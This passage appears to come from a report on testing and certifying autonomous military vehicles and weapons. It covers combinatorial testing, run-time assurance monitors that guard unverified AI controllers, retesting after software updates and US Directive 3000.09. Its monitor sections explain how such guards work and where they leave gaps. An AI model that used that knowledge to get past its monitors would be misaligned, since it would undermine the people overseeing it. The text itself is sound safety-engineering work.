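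Restricting the conditions in which a vehicle may operate makes it less useful. If it needs daylight, dry weather and a closed road, and each is available half the time independently of the others, it can work only an eighth of the time.

The restriction also has to hold in practice. A dispatcher can check the weather before departure, but rain may start halfway through a mission. The vehicle then has to detect the rain and respond safely, and the team has to verify that it can do both. Missions in untested rain limit how low a failure rate the team can claim, just as errors in a simulator do.

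### Splitting the system into modules

If engineers divide $n$ factors among modules with $s$ factors each, there are $n/s$ modules, and testing each one separately takes

$$\frac{n}{s}\,v^s$$

tests. For a fixed module size, this is linear in the number of factors. A vehicle with 24 factors in four modules of six would need 16,384 tests, compared with 281 trillion for every combination.

The saving depends on what each module needs from the others. Engineers write this down as an assume-guarantee contract. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a contract states what a component guarantees about its output, provided that certain assumptions about its input are true. The supply vehicle might have these two:

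| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The lens is clean, and the vehicle drives no faster than 10 metres per second | It reports every obstacle at least 40 metres ahead |
| Driving | Perception reports every obstacle at least 40 metres ahead | The vehicle drives no faster than 10 metres per second and stops before every obstacle |

The team checks that each module keeps its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, and that the other module's guarantees supply those assumptions. Each module relies on the other, but the reasoning is sound if the vehicle starts at rest with a clear road and each guarantee depends only on what the other module did a moment earlier. Nothing in the design guarantees a clean lens, so the team has to justify that assumption separately. *Verification and Validation of Complex and Autonomous Systems* (Gross, 2016) lists AGREE, a software tool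 that either proves that an architecture described by such contracts meets its requirements or produces a counterexample.

Contracts fail when modules affect each other in a way that nobody wrote down. For instance, hard braking tips the vehicle forward and points its camera at the road. The perception module then stops detecting the obstacle, so the driving module releases the brakes. Each module could pass all 4,096 of its own tests, and the vehicle could still hit the obstacle. Once engineers know about the problem, they can add the camera's angle to the perception module as a seventh factor, which raises the total number of tests from 8,192 to 20,480.

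Too many additions of this kind cancel the benefit. If each module had to respond to six four-valued signals from the other, each would have 12 inputs, and the total would be 33.6 million combinations, twice as many as without the split. Some outside conditions may also affect both modules. Rain, for example, blurs the camera image and lengthens the stopping distance. If four of the 12 factors affect both, each module has eight factors and the total is 131,072. A team that tests modules separately should therefore also run some tests on the whole vehicle. Even the 24 drives that cover every pair of settings could expose an interaction missing from the contracts.

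### Isolating the critical code

Code isolation separates critical software, which can cause an accident, from noncritical software, which can't, so that faults in the noncritical code don't spread to the critical code. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends separating flight controls, for example, from other software, and developing critical and noncritical code on separate platforms. Testers can then concentrate on the critical code. The guidebook warns that isolation costs more at first and brings its full benefit only with a modular architecture.

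At the aviation productivity rates given earlier, writing all of the supply vehicle's million lines to the strictest level would take between 379 and 1,515 person-years. If only 50,000 lines are critical and the rest belong at level D, where a failure would be minor, the total falls to between 86 and 249 person-years. The effort still grows roughly linearly with lines of code, but most of the lines take much less work.

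Classifying programs as critical or noncritical is valid only if the isolation between them works. A kernel such as seL4 can stop one program from overwriting another's memory, but it doesn't stop a critical program from using wrong information from a noncritical one. An isolated map program can still give the route planner a wrong map, so engineers have to classify the map program as critical or have critical code check what it sends.

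### Guarding a controller that nobody has verified

Run-time assurance goes further and allows the most complicated part of the system to remain unverified. A simple monitor watches that part in operation and switches to a backup when a limit is about to be crossed. Hobbs and colleagues describe several versions. In one of them, the following happens many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
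2. The monitor predicts the state that the vehicle would be in after carrying out the command.
3. The monitor simulates the backup from that state and checks whether it would bring the vehicle to safety without breaking a limit on the way.
4. If it would, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch sends the backup's command instead.

If the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can rescue it, it will still be in such a state after every cycle. This is true whatever the complex controller does, so according to Hobbs and colleagues, safety verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. Engineers can apply the previous section's proof methods to the guard alone. If the monitor, switch and backup total 5,000 lines of code, a proof at seL4's rate would take about seven person-years, compared with about 1,500 person-years for the whole vehicle.

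Most designs use a simple, verified backup, but the backup can be unverified if the monitor stores the last escape manoeuvre that passed its check. If the backup later fails to find a new manoeuvre that passes, the vehicle follows the stored one. The safety claim then depends on the monitor and its simulation of the vehicle.

An abrupt switch can wear out equipment and alarm passengers, and a vehicle near the limit may flip repeatedly between the two controllers. Engineers can keep the backup in control until some release condition is met. Another kind of guard changes each command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle safe, so it might brake gently at first instead of fully at the last moment. Its interventions are smoother, but it generally needs more computing power.

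Run-time assurance has also begun to give autonomous systems a path to certification. The standards body ASTM International published the first standard for using run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and a second version in 2021.

### Placing the switching boundary

A monitor that waits until a limit is broken is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no backup can save it. For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle in a straight line, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

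$$d = v(t_r + t_c) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ is the time the brakes take to respond, $t_c$ is the time between checks, $a$ is the deceleration and $e$ is the largest error in the measured distance. The table assumes that the supply vehicle's brakes respond in half a second, the monitor checks ten times a second, and the distance sensor is accurate to within a metre.

| Speed, metres per second | Surface | Deceleration, m/s² | Switching distance, metres |
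|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Dry | 4 | 19.5 |
| 10 | Wet | 2 | 32 |
| 20 | Dry | 4 | 63 |
| 20 | Wet | 2 | 113 |

If the monitor can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one, it has to assume the road is wet. At 10 metres per second, the backup then brakes 12.5 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. By the same formula, a vehicle that can detect obstacles only within 50 metres has to stay below about 13 metres per second on a wet road.

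Real vehicles also turn, slide and climb, so the boundary depends on many quantities. Engineers can calculate it in advance by dividing each quantity into slices, but the number of cells this creates again grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Hobbs and colleagues say that such methods generally don't scale to complex systems. The procedure above avoids the grid of cells by simulating the backup from the vehicle's present position. A five-second escape simulated in tenths of a second takes only 50 steps, but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs.

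Uncertainty can bring back some of the exponential growth. If the grip of the tyres could be anywhere within a range, one simulated escape isn't enough. For suitable systems, engineers can run a single simulation with twice as many variables to calculate a box that contains every possible outcome. But one method that Hobbs and colleagues describe then evaluates every corner of the box. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, so with twelve quantities each box has 4,096.

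### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best-known example of run-time assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It compares an F-16's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

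Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the development tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the $3/p$ rule, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 560 recoveries, if the tests were independent and representative. Early in the system's service, the Air Force predicted that it would save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the company that helped to develop it, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives predicted.

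The designers put preventing collisions third on their list of priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. In a 1995 study to decide when it should act, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The resulting rule counts a recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

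A safeguard can fail just when a pilot needs it, as happened in an F-16 crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a partial loss of electrical power 11 seconds after the aircraft took off into cloud. Auto GCAS, which is designed to guard against dangers that include pilot disorientation, failed, and the main horizon display began to give false readings without warning. The pilot became disoriented and ejected, and the $29 million aircraft was destroyed. The board blamed the combination of power loss and cloud, not Auto GCAS.

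The shared power supply created the kind of hidden interaction that can break a contract. If the display and the safeguard each failed independently on one flight in 10,000, they would fail together on only one in 100 million. A shared power fault on one flight in a million would make that about 100 times as frequent. Leaving Auto GCAS on after such a fault wouldn't be safe either. Hobbs and colleagues note that with bad navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the requirements forbid a recovery when a supporting system has failed.

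The record of Auto GCAS is good evidence that a guard can rescue an aircraft from a controller nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. Evidence about AI controllers comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, nearly 5,000 per flight. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

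Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but did not have to during the dogfights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team update the agents and fly them again within hours. In a later campaign, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

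These flights show that a team can test unverified AI in the air without first certifying every line of its code. Because the safety pilots were part of the guard, we can't tell from the flights how safe the AI would be alone. Even if nobody had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the results would only support an upper limit of about 13% on the chance that a flight needs an intervention, and the software kept changing between flights.

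### Certified control for cars

Auto GCAS can look up the height of the ground on a stored map, but a car has to detect whether a pedestrian is in front of it. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that this makes an ordinary monitor inadequate for self-driving cars. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, step in whenever there is danger, and otherwise leave the car alone. A simple monitor that stops the car for every laser reflection will stop it for snowflakes, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Telling snowflakes from a motorcycle takes complicated software, and engineers use a monitor to avoid having to verify software like that.

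Their solution is to make the complex controller supply evidence that its command is safe. The evidence, which they call a certificate, consists of readings from the car's laser scanner, or lidar. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically so that the controller can select readings but not invent them. The controller filters out the snow and passes on the remaining points, and the monitor checks three things:

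- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

The controller can't hide an obstacle by leaving out its reflections, because that would leave a hole in the pattern. If gaps in the pattern can be at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres tall, anything both wider and taller than that would block at least one required point. The approach works because checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The monitor's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, however complicated the controller is.

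The researchers tested the idea on a car one-tenth of full size, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear apart from confetti. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, but these would need verifying too if safety depended on the controller.

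The team proved by hand that the monitor's code does what its specification says. They also used an automatic solver to check, for up to 100 points, that the three conditions rule out a large enough obstacle within the stopping distance. They designed two more monitors for following lanes but had not verified them. The design worked in tests of a few staged situations, but the paper gives no rate of missed obstacles or false alarms.

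The certificate covers only the size and position of obstacles. Jackson and colleagues point out that their monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and that it can miss a tall but very thin object. In open country, the supply vehicle would probably stop for tall grass. If a fault in the controller produces a bad certificate, the vehicle stops even if the road is clear.

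### What a monitor leaves unguarded

A monitor can enforce only a limit that engineers can state and the vehicle can sense. For example, it can enforce "stay out of water deeper than 50 centimetres" if the depth sensor works, but it can't enforce "don't take a foolish route". The Department of Defense guidebook describes finding a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

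A vehicle can also stay within the collision limit without doing its job, for example by never leaving the depot. The guard might keep the collision rate below one mission in a million while the vehicle fails to deliver its load on one mission in five. The team still has to test the complex controller on representative missions to find out how often it delivers, and the guard may lower that rate by intervening.

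False alarms are a problem because monitors check so often. At ten checks a second, an eight-hour mission involves 288,000 checks. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the vehicle will stop needlessly about three times per mission. To limit this to one false stop in ten missions, fewer than one check in 2.9 million can give a false alarm. Engineers can reduce false alarms by moving the boundary closer to the danger, but this leaves less margin for a slippery road or a faulty sensor.

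Every backup must be able to bring its vehicle to a safe state. A ground vehicle can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing, in a rising river or under fire. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup may have to fly it in circles, and a spacecraft's backup may have to put it in an orbit that avoids nearby spacecraft. Circling uses fuel, so the monitor also has to make sure the aeroplane has enough left to land.

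Several monitors can require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted area. A single monitor that accounts for both dangers can select a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are each easier to verify, but the switch becomes harder to verify because each extra monitor doubles the number of possible alarm combinations.

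Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would be enough, or where a failure would endanger neither safety nor the mission. Run-time assurance adds components that can fail, evidence that the certifying authority has to examine, and possible openings for a cyberattack.

### Collision limits and target identification

For an autonomous weapon, some limits are easy to state. Hobbs and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft flying at the same height must stay at least 30 metres apart. If their positions are $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the rule is

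$$\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2} \ge 30$$

The monitor needs the positions and speeds of both aircraft and a model of how quickly they can turn, but no information about what either aircraft is for.

A rule to attack only military targets has no such formula. One of two identical trucks may carry ammunition and the other refugees, so whether a truck is a military target may depend on facts that no sensor on the weapon can measure. Jackson and colleagues, writing about cars, observe that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down the right output for every input. The difficulty is at least as great for a weapon, since an enemy may disguise its trucks. A monitor that could reliably recognise a military target would need the same kind of complicated software it was supposed to check. A certificate like the one for lidar wouldn't help much, because it shows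 an object's position and size but not who is inside.

Engineers can still use a monitor to block attacks outside a set area or time, within a set distance of a listed hospital, or without an operator's approval. These limits leave fewer situations in which a mistaken identification can kill someone. Inside the permitted area and time, the weapon can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and only testing the identification software itself can show that it rarely does so.

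Holding fire is a simple backup to program and usually the safest response to doubt. But if the weapon defends a ship against incoming missiles, a false alarm that makes it hold fire could lead to the crew's deaths.

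## Verifying again after software changes

A trial measures one version of the supply vehicle's software, and strictly speaking its result no longer applies once the army installs the next version. Under the $3/p$ rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 missions without a failure, so testing $R$ releases a year takes $30{,}000R$ missions. A team that releases every two weeks needs 780,000 test missions a year, about 21 times as many missions as a fleet of 100 vehicles carries out in service.

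| Releases a year | Failure-free missions | Vehicles needed, one mission a day each | Computers needed, one minute per mission |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30,000 | 82 | 1 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 329 | 1 |
| 26 | 780,000 | 2,137 | 2 |
| 365 | 10.95 million | 30,000 | 21 |

The work of verifying again grows in proportion to the number of releases, far more slowly than exponentially. Even so, real trials of every release become infeasible long before simulating every release becomes difficult.

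More releases also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit $p$ has a 5% chance of completing its trial without a failure. If all 26 releases in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is 74%. To keep that chance at 5% with $R$ releases a year, each release needs about $\ln(R/0.05)/p$ missions. For 26 releases, that is about 62,500 missions each, or 1.6 million in total.

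### Rerunning tests and tracing changes

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. The 121 drives that cover every triple of settings take one computer two hours, so the team can run them after every release. They catch common faults, but they can't replace the trial. If an update introduces a fault that strikes one drive in 1,000 at random, 121 drives have an 89% chance of missing it.

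Teams usually add a test for each new feature and each fault they fix, so the test set keeps growing. If it grows by 50 drives per release, the 26th release needs 1,300 drives and the year's total is 17,550. The total grows quadratically, so twice as many releases would need almost four times as many drives. One computer can still run the first year's drives in only 12 days.

A team can also trace which parts of the vehicle a change affects and retest only those. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends thorough testing of changes to critical modules and limited testing of changes to isolated noncritical ones. Suppose 5% of the vehicle's code is critical, and each change is equally likely to fall anywhere in the code. A release with 20 changes then has a 64% chance of changing critical code, so about 17 of the 26 releases would need the full trial. If the team holds critical changes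 for two releases a year, it needs 60,000 missions instead of 780,000.

When software changes, engineers have to trace assumptions as well as code. Suppose the perception module's tests cover speeds only up to 10 metres per second. Those tests remain valid if engineers rewrite the driving module and it still keeps to that limit. If the new version drives at 12, the tests no longer cover the vehicle's real speeds, even though the perception code hasn't changed.

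A third way to save effort is to run both versions on the same recorded missions and look for differences. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists this method, differential testing, among those it recommends. If $q$ is the probability that the new version does something harmful on a mission where the old one didn't, then

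$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + q$$

Suppose the versions behave differently on 60 of 30,000 recorded missions, and experts judge all 60 differences harmless. That supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 on $q$. Together with the original trial, it supports a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the new version's failure rate, at 90% confidence. At ten minutes per mission, the experts need 10 hours to review the 60 missions, compared with 5,000 hours for all 30,000.

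If the team compares each release only with its predecessor, the limits add up, reaching 27 in 10,000 after 26 releases. Comparing each release with the version that went through the trial avoids this. But a recording can't show what happens once the new version acts differently from the recorded one. A simulator has to continue the mission from there, so the simulator's errors matter again.

### Partial credit for earlier missions

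Statisticians have looked for a middle course between reusing evidence from old missions in full and discarding it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through one winter and now has to drive in summer. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs instead of a complete set of probabilities. The method then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the evidence.

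In their example, the car should fail in at most 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor starts 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief rests on data showing that 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

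If the same rate of exchange applied to the supply vehicle's releases, each one after the first would need 26,400 new missions instead of 30,000, and the year's total would fall from 780,000 to 690,000. Even that total is probably too low, because the credit levels off as old evidence accumulates. However much winter driving there is, only summer driving can remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

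The published confidence figures also need checking. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a minimum confidence of 84.4%. But an assessor can satisfy all the stated conditions by assigning 80% probability to a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20% to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of only 82.7%.

The example keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two methods that do cover changes to the vehicle. One argues from safe operation before a change, but it assumes that the change was an improvement, which is often what the tester is trying to establish. The other combines evidence from earlier operation with prior confidence that the software is free of faults, and can strengthen a claim when there is little evidence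 from after the change. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that each additional failure greatly increases the operational testing needed to support a claim.

### Why retraining defeats change tracing

When a programmer edits the braking code, a colleague can list the lines that changed and the functions that use them. Retraining the vehicle's perception network may change every weight, and every weight can affect the response to any image, so any of the network's behaviour may change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) concludes that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim about a machine-learning component, because nobody can explain the component's behaviour well enough. According to the Department of Defense manual, even repeating the training on identical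 data may produce a different network.

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still fail tests that the old one passed. Suppose the old network misses 200 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the retrained one misses 150, including 100 that the old one detected. The error rate has fallen by a quarter, but 100 tests that used to pass now fail. Researchers call these negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem with two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three. An update can even reverse correct answers that the old model gave with high confidence, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

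In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in language models. They gave the same problems to the older and newer model in each of five pairs and checked the programs the models wrote with automatic tests. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the flips weren't random variation between runs.

| Set of programming problems | Problems in set | Solved by older model | Of those, failed by newer model |
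|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 164 | 43–125 | 10–17 |
| MBPP | 500 | 121–296 | 17–40 |

The ranges across the five pairs imply that every update broke at least 8% of the HumanEval problems that the older model had solved, and nearly 6% or more of the MBPP ones. In one case, the older model correctly calculated the number of collisions between two groups of $n$ cars as $n^2$, but its successor gave $n(n-1)/2$.

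Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities the two versions assign to an answer. No sign worked best for every task and update, so testers can't yet rely on one simple indicator to choose which old cases to recheck. The study used small language models, and some of the updates were whole new generations, so its percentages are weak evidence about a lightly retrained driving network. The results do show that a team can't assume a new version will pass every test the old one passed.

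Testers can easily repeat some of this checking on stored images, but a test set becomes less useful with repeated use. If developers see the results on the same images after each of 26 releases, they can end up tuning the network to those images. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that testers withhold from developers, and recommends enlarging it over time.

### The case for dropping mandatory retests

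Captain Jason Nunes, a US Army signal officer, argues in the undated AFCEA opinion piece *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning* that the Pentagon should stop requiring tests after every software change. He reads Directive 3000.09 as requiring extensive testing after any modification, and says this cancels the advantage of software that improves itself in small steps. He argues that dropping the requirement would speed up improvement, free programmers for other work and help the United States keep its lead over China. He considers the risk small because machine learning has narrow uses and a human must still order any attack.

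The table of release rates supports part of this. A vehicle that learned something every day would need 30,000 test vehicles driving daily, which no army would pay for. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each learned separately would produce 100 new versions a day.

The argument about speed is much weaker when the tests are simulated. A thousand computers can run 30,000 one-minute missions in half an hour. One computer can run 300 missions in five hours, enough to show that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1 mission in 100. If an untested update made it fail on 1 mission in 20, a fleet of 100 would have about five failures a day. Running 300 simulated missions first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, provided the simulator could reproduce it. Automated tests also take little of the programmers' time.

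Requiring a human to approve each attack is only a partial safeguard, because the officer relies on the machine's description of the target. An update that makes the machine mistake buses for troop carriers can mislead the officer too. Small updates can also add up to a large change. The Department of Defense guidebook calls test results for systems that learn in service a "snapshot", and warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. A vehicle that learns all summer might forget how to drive on ice, even though no single day's update would look dangerous.

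A verified monitor offers a compromise, because the controller it guards can keep learning while the collision limit stays in force.

### Fielding faster than testers can assess

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the Pentagon's two previous directors of operational testing, take nearly the opposite view. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they objected to an order that cut the testing office's resources by 80%. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), a longer paper written with John Robert of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, they argue that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. They propose automatic regression and security checks on every code change, validated digital twins (detailed simulations that engineers keep up to date with the real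 system), limited releases that operators can quickly reverse, and independent oversight.

Five computers can keep up with the automatic checks if programmers make 50 changes a day and each change triggers the 121 drives. Reviewing the results is harder. If experts spend ten minutes on each of the 121 drives for 26 releases, they need 524 hours, or 13 working weeks, for one type of vehicle. If an office loses four-fifths of its resources while the number of releases doubles, it has a tenth as much for each release.

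Digital twins can simulate the 780,000 missions. As with any simulator, it takes about 30,000 real missions to show that a twin's errors matter on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000. The team can reuse that result for later releases, which is far cheaper than running a real trial for each one. It can't reuse the result indefinitely, because a new version may depend on parts of the twin that the old version hardly used, such as the part of the tyre model that covers driving faster on wet clay.

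Schmidt and Guertin's own example shows how slow validation can be. The Pentagon abandoned its first attempt at a joint simulator for the F-35 fighter and started again. The second version succeeded only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft.

Releasing an update to a few vehicles first is better at limiting the damage from a bad version than at detecting one. If the army installs a new version on five vehicles in a fleet of 100 for two weeks, those five complete 70 missions. A version that fails on 1 mission in 1,000 has a 93% chance of completing all 70 without a failure. But if it does fail, the other 95 vehicles are still running the old software.

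The paper also claims that the difficulty of testing a network of weapons, sensors and command posts "grows exponentially with every new link". This is true if every combination of versions must be tested, since ten systems that could each be running any of three versions have 59,049 combinations. But the ten systems form only 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of versions, for a total of 405. One joint test of all ten systems covers 45 of these, so a covering array, which is a set of tests chosen to include every such combination at least once, could cover all 405 in a small number of tests. These tests could still miss failures that occur only when three or more systems are running particular versions.

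Calculations can't settle how much independence is worth, and both men are defending an office they used to run. But there is a statistical reason for independence. If a programme repeats trials until one succeeds, or reports only the successful ones, its stated confidence is meaningless, so someone outside the programme has to count every attempt.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

The Pentagon has adopted much of the continuous-testing approach. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction encourages the use of AI in software development while holding developers fully accountable for the resulting code.

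The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". This code, including AI-written tests, must go through the same or similarly rigorous review and security testing as handwritten code. Reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs, safety implications and security weaknesses. Programmes must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

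The instruction requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Other code must also be reviewed, but the instruction doesn't state that a person must do all of that review. If a release contains 5,000 AI-written lines and a reviewer reads 200 an hour, reading everything takes 25 hours. If only 5% of the lines are critical, the mandatory human review takes 75 minutes. Limiting human review to those lines is safe only if the team has classified the code correctly.

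The instruction tells programmes to automate testing as far as practical and give developers, users and testers feedback with every code change. Operational testers must accept validated automated results and data from service as evidence if these are realistic enough. Automation doesn't replace periodic, independent government security tests. For software that uses AI, programmes must verify performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. Programmes set those benchmarks themselves, so the instruction doesn't determine whether a release of the supply vehicle needs 121 drives or 30,000 missions.

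### Signs that old evidence no longer applies

The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to decide in advance what will trigger renewed testing after fielding. Some triggers are changes to the machine, such as a new sensor or data feed. One easily overlooked trigger is compressing a network to run on a smaller computer, which can change its outputs even without retraining.

Other signs come from the system's surroundings. If 8% of the trial missions took place at night in the rain, a fleet of 100 should have about 240 such missions a month. Random variation would rarely change that number by more than 30, so 300 would mean that the operational profile has changed. The manual calls for detecting this kind of drift in a system's input data promptly.

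Failures are the most direct sign, but they are slow to appear. If the failure rate were at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the fleet's 3,000 monthly missions would include two or more failures in about 4% of months, and three or more in fewer than 1 month in 250. Three failures in a month are therefore strong evidence that the rate has risen above the limit.

The safety monitor can give earlier warning because it intervenes much more often than the vehicle fails. If it took over on 1 mission in 50 during the trial and now takes over on 1 in 20, it will intervene about 50 times in ten days of service instead of 20. The cause might be a worn sensor, a faulty update or a muddier road.

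The manual also calls for the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. After going back, the evidence for the earlier version applies again if an update caused the problem, but not if the roads or the enemy have changed since that evidence was collected.

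## Meeting US acquisition rules for autonomous weapons

Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, its developers must show officials that it behaves as intended. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out what their evidence must cover. The latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it.

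The supply vehicle carries no weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it. If the army mounted a gun on it to shoot down attacking drones, the rules would depend on who or what picks the targets. Those rules have changed since the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Version of the vehicle | Directive applies | Senior review, 2012 text | Senior review, 2023 text |
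|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | No | No | No |
| Gun fires only at targets an operator has selected | Yes | No | No |
| Gun selects drones itself, and an operator can stop it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gun selects people as targets itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row changed because the 2012 exemption covered only weapons that defend crewed vehicles and installations. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as an operator supervises the weapons and they attack equipment rather than people.

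### What the evidence has to show

All three armed versions have to go through rigorous verification and realistic testing, even those that don't need senior review. Under the 2023 text, the testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt
- keeps each attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator
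- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

Developers can meet part of the second requirement with run-time assurance, since a simple monitor can block shots outside a set area.

After initial operational testing, changes to the weapon require further verification and testing to check that they haven't degraded its critical safety features. Testers must also confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram any AI in the weapon. These requirements are in tension because each quick correction creates a new version to test.

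For weapons that need senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give approval before formal development and again before fielding, with a different under secretary replacing one of the two at the second review. The officials check the design and test plans at the first review, then check the results, operator training and arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, lists a provision requiring the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

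### How the text changed in 2023

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, calls the revision the first major update since 2012. The revision is 24 pages long, up from 15, but experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the rules without adding major new limits. Several of the wording changes matter for testers.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
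| Enemy | Adaptive | Adaptive, using "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Software changes | Regression test required | Best available methods, with automated tools where feasible |
| New operating states | Testing of each one required | Tailored testing, as the director of operational testing directs |
| Items checked at senior review | 5 before development, 6 before fielding | 7 before development, 7 before fielding |
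| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, but a separate clause still requires legal reviews |

Replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence" brings the directive closer to what trials can show, because no number of successful missions can ensure that the next one will succeed. The 2012 version required testing of each new operating state. That testing now depends on instructions from the director of operational testing, so the strength of the rule depends on how much that office can oversee.

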